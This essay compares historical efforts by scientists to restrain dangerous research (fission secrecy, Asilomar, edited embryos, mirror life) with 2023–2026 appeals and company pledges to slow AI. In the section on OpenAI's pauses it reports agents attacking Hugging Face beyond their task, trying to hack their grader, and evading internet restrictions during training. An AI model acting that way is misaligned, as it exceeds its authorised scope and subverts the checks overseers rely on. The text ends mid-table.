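Szilard's friends then tried to recruit everyone else. They proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, so that the date would show who had been first, but that the journals hold them until it was safe to publish. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the plan in Britain. Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted that a bomb was practical or that secrecy would work. A rival group in Washington also joined, as did the editor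 of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. The Americans' commitment was in effect conditional. Eugene Wigner, who was helping Szilard, warned a British colleague that the Americans would lose out if they held back and scientists elsewhere did not.

The French refused. They were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear weapons, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for work on power. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His group also doubted that papers passed around privately in four countries would stay out of Germany, or that everybody would keep to such an unusual pact. A press report had wrongly credited the Washington group with discovering the neutrons first, which made it look as if the secret was already out. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that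 he thought it best to publish now.

As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, also did not know how much support Szilard had gathered, and he let the American papers go to print. This looks partly like the assurance problem in a stag hunt, because many physicists were willing to wait to publish, but the two men whose decisions mattered most did not know it. Joliot-Curie might have published even if he had known, since he had other reasons to do so.

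On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That may be too generous, because fission was a German discovery and German physicists could probably have worked out its military importance without the French estimate.

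Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission in the autumn of 1939, after the war began, and Szilard kept urging the Americans to do the same. He withheld his paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. He had also suggested paying young physicists extra for results they could not publish, since they had no reputation yet and would lose the most from secrecy. When Fermi found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured the same quantity incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

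Around June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system for withholding fission research from publication. He headed a subcommittee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before they printed it. Authors would keep their claim to priority, and Breit expected the papers to be published eventually. Within a few weeks he controlled what American scientists published on fission, without any government involvement. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him, as France was falling to the Germans, that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

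But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### The letter to Roosevelt

The physicists who wanted secrecy still wanted the research to continue, so that they could reach the bomb before Germany did. In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians and might help keep the Belgian Congo's uranium away from Germany. Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections in Washington, advised them to write to President Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed the letter on 2 August. Sachs delivered it in October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee.

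The committee did very little. At its first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that morale wins wars, not weapons. Wigner replied that perhaps somebody should then cut the army's budget. The officer promised them $2,000 for graphite, which was later raised to $6,000. By Szilard's account, no American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium was under way between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Szilard finally told the government that he would publish his reactor design unless it acted. Columbia received a $40,000 government contract in November 1940.

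Katja Grace, who later wrote the essay on slowing AI, studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of her findings, concludes that the letter alerted Roosevelt, but that his committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Much of the impetus came from British work showing that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. The letter still helped start the project, because it brought government money to the reactor research that eventually led to plutonium.

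Grace also found that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, though this may have made little difference because the German project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard and the later missile race, argues that the race for the bomb was based on a mistake, since the Nazis decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, and that fear of a German bomb mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Szilard could not have known this in 1939. But the American project continued after Germany was out of the race, and by then he had little say in it. In July 1945 he collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without giving it a chance to surrender, but the petition had no effect.

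### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about this, and Berg decided not to do it after talking to colleagues and friends.

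A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for combining DNA from any two organisms. His audience at a conference on nucleic acids was excited but uneasy. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg. In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that used genes from animal viruses. It also asked them to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

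*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that some scientists disagreed but everyone complied. It helped that the signatories included Berg, Boyer and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen. They were among the people best placed to do the experiments, so others had less reason to fear that a rival would do them first. The committee had also named particular experiments and promised a conference to decide what to do next, which made it easier to wait.

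The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, which also hosted a meeting on AI 42 years later. Lawyers, journalists and officials attended as well as scientists. The organisers put ordinary science on the programme, partly because they thought scientists would get bored talking only about risk. They kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier but left two of the hardest questions for later.

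The participants voted to resume research under safety rules, and the pause ended after about seven months. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of its grants, and scientists it did not fund followed them voluntarily. The agency relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 the rules restricted very little.

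The feared organisms never appeared. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so their experiments were less novel than they had thought. This suggests that the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, but they could not have learned that by waiting for a disaster. Their mistake did little harm, and some of the precautions were useful anyway because newcomers were entering the field without training in handling dangerous organisms. Berg has since described better laboratory safety as one of Asilomar's most important results.

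The pause also came just before there was serious money in the field. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in 1976. Persuading the same people to stop would probably have been harder after that.

### The edited embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any child born from it can pass the change on. A tool called CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, organised a meeting in California's Napa Valley. Berg attended, as did David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser. That spring the participants published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from trying to produce edited babies while scientists and the public discussed the consequences. Another group argued in *Nature* that scientists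 should stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory.

Within weeks a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies, which went against the *Nature* appeal but not the *Science* one. In December an international summit in Washington, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organise, supported laboratory research but declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until there was enough evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight, and someone looking for permission could read this as giving it.

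He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, later cited that report in his defence. He had also attended a meeting on the ethics of gene editing that Doudna helped to organise in Berkeley in January 2017. In November 2018, just before a second international summit, he announced the birth of twin girls. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 in their embryos to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from infecting his child. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

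Several scientists in the United States had known something about his plans:

- Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, worked with him on the project and was reportedly present when some of the parents gave their consent. His lawyers denied that he had taken part in the human research.
- Stephen Quake of Stanford, another former supervisor, heard about the idea in 2016 and told He to get ethical approval. Stanford later cleared Quake of misconduct.
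- Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, learned of the plan in February 2018 and told He that it was reckless.
- Mark DeWitt of Berkeley advised him against it.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, received an email about the pregnancy in April 2018. He objected and asked not to hear any more about it, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until the news came out.

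Most of these men tried to talk him out of it, but none of them made the plan public. They had heard about it in confidence, and it was not obvious whom to tell. Some may also have thought an objection from a senior colleague would stop him. So a determined person could hear the arguments from some of the best-known people in his field and go ahead anyway.

Most of the other laboratories with the necessary skills did not edit babies, which is a respectable record for a voluntary norm. One violation of this norm harms a few children, but the same record would be a failure for a technology where one violation could cause a global catastrophe. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called for a temporary international moratorium on edited babies. Other scientists preferred to set standards for eventual use, and no binding international moratorium followed. China made the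 practice a crime from 2021.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of them, and nobody has built one.

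In 2018 the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, held a workshop for synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, to look for ambitious projects. One suggestion was a mirror cell. John Glass, who works on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, was among the 80 or 90 specialists there. He recalled that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea", and several groups received money to start work. DeMarco reports his account in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

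Some of these researchers then examined the idea with specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, predators might not be able to digest it, and most antibiotics would probably do little. It would find less food than an ordinary bacterium, but perhaps still enough to spread. If it escaped, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants around the world.

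In December 2024, the group published its warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. The 38 scientists behind it included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of them writing for Think Global Health. Some had spent years working towards the technology they were now asking everyone not to build.

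The synthetic biologists changed their minds, unlike the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI experiment, probably partly because of the kind of evidence available. They knew how they might build a mirror cell but were not experts on what it would do to an immune system. People from other fields could tell them, and much of what those people said rested on existing experiments. The AI sceptics had no comparable evidence. The synthetic biologists also had less to lose. Work on ordinary synthetic cells continues, and Glass thought the techniques needed for mirror cells would help with those too. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an ordinary synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

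Funders and scientific bodies responded quickly. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. Scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at later meetings in Manchester and Singapore. After consulting scientists and industry, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, as a step towards stronger government action.

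Official bodies had gone further by the autumn of 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". In July the United States banned federal funding for work on mirror organisms. One short footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds them to a list of prohibited work on dangerous biological agents. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy does not apply to most purely computational research, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop privately funded projects.

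There is still no binding global ban, and scientists disagree about where to draw the line. A rule against only mirror bacteria might allow someone to develop every part needed to build them. A rule that also covered the parts could block useful medicines. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, proposes closer scrutiny as research approaches a complete organism.

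The warning could also draw the attention of people who might misuse the idea, though the cost of building a mirror bacterium gives some protection. James Smith, who directs a fund set up to study the problem, told 80,000 Hours that estimates run from $500 million to $1 billion. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the *Science* article, argues that the threat is distant and avoidable, but "only if we have common knowledge of it". That is persuasive as long as the main danger is a curious scientist, but the risk of drawing attention may matter more as the technology becomes cheaper.

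The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. This is encouraging, but it is easy to give up work that nobody expected to finish for at least ten years, and this restraint will not really be tested until a laboratory could finish the work in a year or two.

### The cases compared with AI

| Case | Who had to hold back | Cost of stopping | How clear the danger was | Rivalry | Enforcement |
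|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Two leading groups and several other laboratories | Credit and funding, though research continued | Disputed in 1939 | Approaching war, then war | None at first, then journal editors and Breit's committee |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small academic field | A delay of months to some experiments | Specific but speculative | Mostly academic | Peer pressure, then conditions on grants |
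| Germline editing, 2015–18 | Any skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | Low for most, but a chance of fame for the first | Clear for the child, disputed for society | Scientific prestige | Guidelines and patchy national rules, with prison afterwards |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | A few groups | Low, since related work continues | Widely accepted in the field, but untested | Little | Refusals by funders and a US funding ban |
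| Advanced AI, late 2026 | At least five large companies, plus Chinese and open-weight developers | Billions of dollars and perhaps the lead | Disputed even among experts | Commercial and international | Mostly voluntary policies and a few laws |

Holding back is harder in AI than in recombinant DNA or mirror life because it costs more and the rivalry is stronger. AI most resembles fission, where a few groups were at a similar stage, experts disagreed about the danger and a hostile state might have been ahead. The fission case suggests that AI companies will hold back only if each knows that the others have agreed, and that the request should come from people they respect. Szilard's plan failed partly because Joliot-Curie heard about it from the wrong people. AI companies today would at least know who their competitors are and could contact them directly.

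But the fission case is a poor precedent for slowing AI down, because the physicists only stopped publishing. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and they still race. The letter to Roosevelt is a closer parallel to warning a government about AI. It suggests that an official who hears that a rival state may be building a decisive weapon will eventually want one too, and that the people who warn the official will not decide how their government uses the weapon.

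The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is a better model for requesting a delay. Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to briefly delay specific experiments, stopped doing those experiments themselves, and arranged a meeting to decide when the delay should end. AI companies might similarly forgo one kind of training run for a few months and then decide on safeguards. Grace judged in 2015 that recombinant DNA concerns had more support from leading scientists than AI risk did, since AI researchers rarely led the efforts on AI safety. That gap has narrowed now that the heads of several AI companies have signed warnings about extinction. But the financial difference between the two cases has grown, because an AI company would have to explain a pause to its shareholders, whereas Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of research.

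Enforcement is also harder to copy. The National Institutes of Health could impose safety rules because it paid for much of the research, and the US government is now using its funding the same way against mirror life. No public funder has that kind of power over OpenAI or Google. The nearest equivalents are chip makers and cloud companies, but they profit when AI companies train more.

If AI development follows the pattern of germline editing, most developers will respect a widely shared norm, but somebody will eventually break it, and colleagues may know in advance. He Jiankui's confidants had nowhere obvious to report his plans, a problem that lawmakers can address. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of AI companies who report catastrophic dangers. The comparison is less useful for enforcement after the fact. A court was able to imprison He Jiankui because the harm he did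 was too small to disrupt the legal system, whereas an AI catastrophe could leave no court able to act.

Mirror life is the most hopeful precedent for outreach, because researchers who had wanted to build something dangerous learned about the risk and stopped. Explaining the danger clearly would accomplish less with AI, because its builders have been hearing the argument for more than a decade and have no harmless version of their product that would be as profitable. The precedent may fit better for techniques that companies do not yet use or depend on. Asking for restraint on AI would have been easier when the field was more like synthetic biology was in 2018.

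### Which cases people remember

These four cases are not a representative sample of warnings to scientists. MIRI asked Grace to study Asilomar because people cited it as an example of scientists averting a danger, and chose Szilard for a similar reason. Famous cases are likely to involve a dramatic success or failure, or a famous scientist. Most warnings that colleagues ignored and that turned out not to matter have probably left no trace outside private letters.

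Warnings could seem more effective than they are if historians remember the successes better than the failures. Suppose scientists have issued 100 warnings and 20 led to restraint. If historians remember 80 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures, they will know of 16 successes and eight failures. They would conclude that warnings work two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one-fifth.

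The bias can also run the other way, because early restraint leaves little to write about. If Berg had dropped his experiment in 1972 and nobody had found an easier method, few people would know that Pollack had objected. Some well-documented episodes also now get little attention. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year, and then many of them resumed the work. People who discuss AI mention this case much less often than Asilomar, although it is more recent and ended less tidily.

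The choice of cases also depends on the definition. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* uses a narrow one, in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues, and finds at least two examples and several other contenders. AI Impacts has looked instead for early efforts to deal with a novel danger that was still years away, and includes Szilard's secret patent of 1934. That patent would not meet the narrow definition, and it neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

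These cases are too few to give a reliable success rate for AI, but they suggest specific problems to look for, such as a decision-maker who doesn't know that others have agreed. Ord (2022), in a study of the atomic bomb's lessons for other technologies, recommends reading the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

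## Requests to delay AI and how the companies answered

People outside the AI companies made the first public requests to delay AI, and the companies did not comply. Employees made a milder request in July 2026. By November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits, provided the limits also applied to their rivals.

### Appeals from outside the companies

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but few signatories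 could have stopped a leading company's training run. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability, and Elon Musk signed in the same month that he registered xAI.

No leading laboratory paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and in May Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria in order to understand human psychology.

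That is a good answer if a pause is useful only for technical research, but people could also have used the time to work out how to inspect a laboratory or compare two companies' models. Three years later, the companies' own employees were complaining that nobody had done this.

In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement about extinction, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It made no request, so anyone could sign it and carry on as before. That month Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also published a proposal for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes them as saying such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created". They wanted an international authority with powers of inspection,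 and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. OpenAI's leaders had described something like pacing more than three years before they endorsed it in an emergency.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement asked much more of them than the six-month pause the institute had requested in 2023. A company could estimate what it would lose in six months, but a ban that lasts until scientists agree might never end.

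In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London to get Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt work on frontier models if the other leading companies did so too. Neither company agreed to these demands.

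The London protesters had asked for a conditional commitment, and Hassabis later moved towards their position. In July 2026 Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, named him among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

### What the employees asked for

Chan made that remark in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately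 setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not say when those tools should be used to slow it down.

People who wanted different things accepted that wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that surviving the race required companies and countries to coordinate and slow down. Sutskever wrote that only an international effort could work, and that a badly designed one could make things worse. As with the 2015 Puerto Rico letter, a signature shows only that the person accepted a modest request.

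However, the signatories had much more power than those of 2015. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. None of the 20 most prominent signatories was from xAI. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Szilard's plan lacked this in 1939, when the physicists who had to decide didn't know how many others had agreed. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

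### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its safety policy of September 2023, Anthropic had promised more than its employees were now requesting. It pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

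The change fits the theory of the assurance game, in which a player who expects others to race does better by racing too. It also made the promise nearly worthless in practice, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were soon releasing flagship models within days of one another. A safety policy that a company can rewrite alone gives its rivals little assurance and the public little protection. Still, in November Anthropic postponed training a model although it had no comfortable lead, a delay that the revised policy apparently did not require.

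### The July attack and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The testing organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei says they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody.

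OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) used to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" so engineers could work on securing its systems.

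On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this came at a "real competitive cost", which the company has not quantified.

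Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it must have resumed much of the paused work within two months. Customers got a new model only a few weeks later than planned.

### The September agreement

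On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published the essay in which he called for the pace of AI development to slow. In it he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
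3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the whole exchange took nine hours. Three days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described OpenAI's own appeal for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes Altman saying that pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

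The executives did not agree to stop anything. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," Altman wrote a few days later, in a post reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He did describe one concrete change, which was that OpenAI now prepared a "safety case" before some training runs that it expected to increase a model's abilities substantially. A safety case is a written argument that the run is safe enough to begin. Earlier safety policies had mainly dealt with finished models.

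For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The comparison is optimistic, since inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can measure how quickly software improves.

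The Chinese response remained unclear. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that many people in China shared the executives' concerns, but that Beijing saw itself as the underdog. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would follow their government, which had its own reason to care about safety, since its nightmare would be a Chinese model attacking a critical Chinese system.

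The American government was openly hostile. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance told companies that thought they were building Frankenstein's monster to stop, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Vance had a point, because the companies could stop their own work without a law and needed one only to stop their competitors.

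On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, and Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Signing was voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, so it gave the companies a shared document to cite but no reason to believe that a rival would keep its word when doing so was against its own interests.

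### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the companies asked again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits that day. Ya Libnan's reprint of the column, *AI leaders beg* (2026), notes that no new law or real enforcement had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI made longer proposals.

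#### Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies must slow down enough to steer safely. Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

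Anthropic also reassigned staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved and more than 100 others were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also begun training and running its most sensitive models on restricted groups of computers, to make their weights harder to steal. Some of these measures would have made sense for any company with valuable software, but moving staff away from making models more capable is a sacrifice.

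Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the loss.

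Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), staff may still use the model for safety and security research during that time if they have judged it safe. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

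A fixed wait matters most if progress is about to accelerate sharply. In the 2010 toy model with r = 2, the time between doublings shrinks towards zero. If each new generation of AI must wait 14 days before working on the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 90-day wait about four.

A wait has less effect when development is slower. If a company needs 120 days to produce each generation and can't begin without help from the last one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. In practice, researchers would keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter. A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, unless somebody decides how large a step counts as a new generation. The wait does at least give human researchers time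 to look for problems in a model before it helps build the next one.

#### The law Amodei asked for

Amodei no longer thought that voluntary measures were enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
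- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts with access like that of employees would check whether a company follows its safety rules.
- **A limit on self-improvement.** Companies would observe the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.
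- **Pacing.** A regulator could stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

UA.News reports that Amodei also considered limiting how much computing power companies spend on improving capabilities, but preferred capability thresholds. A limit on computing is easier to check, because outsiders can count chips, but it is cruder, because it would slow safe and unsafe developers equally. A threshold would address the danger directly, but it only works if tests can detect that danger. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried about models that have become better at deceiving the people who monitor them.

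Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with most of the proposals but doubts that they would constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily manipulate. He also notes that Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its own separate policy.

Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped, so Amodei might turn down even a universal pause. He promises to stop if he ever decides that AI can't be built safely, but the promise is hard to rely on because he doesn't say what would change his mind.

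#### OpenAI

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

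They would enforce the limits through a series of thresholds. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the next. The first threshold's criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards to avoid putting careful developers "at a competitive disadvantage".

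OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

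Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, found in 2022 that even small language models were better than humans at guessing the next word, though nobody would call those models superintelligent. The measure could be an early sign that a new model is a large advance on the last one. Society would still have to decide how much smarter than people to let AI become, which Altman called "a very deep question".

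OpenAI's proposal is bolder than Anthropic's in principle but less specific about how it would work. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. According to Business Standard, neither company has defined the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy.

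### What stopped, and who could check

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who could verify it |
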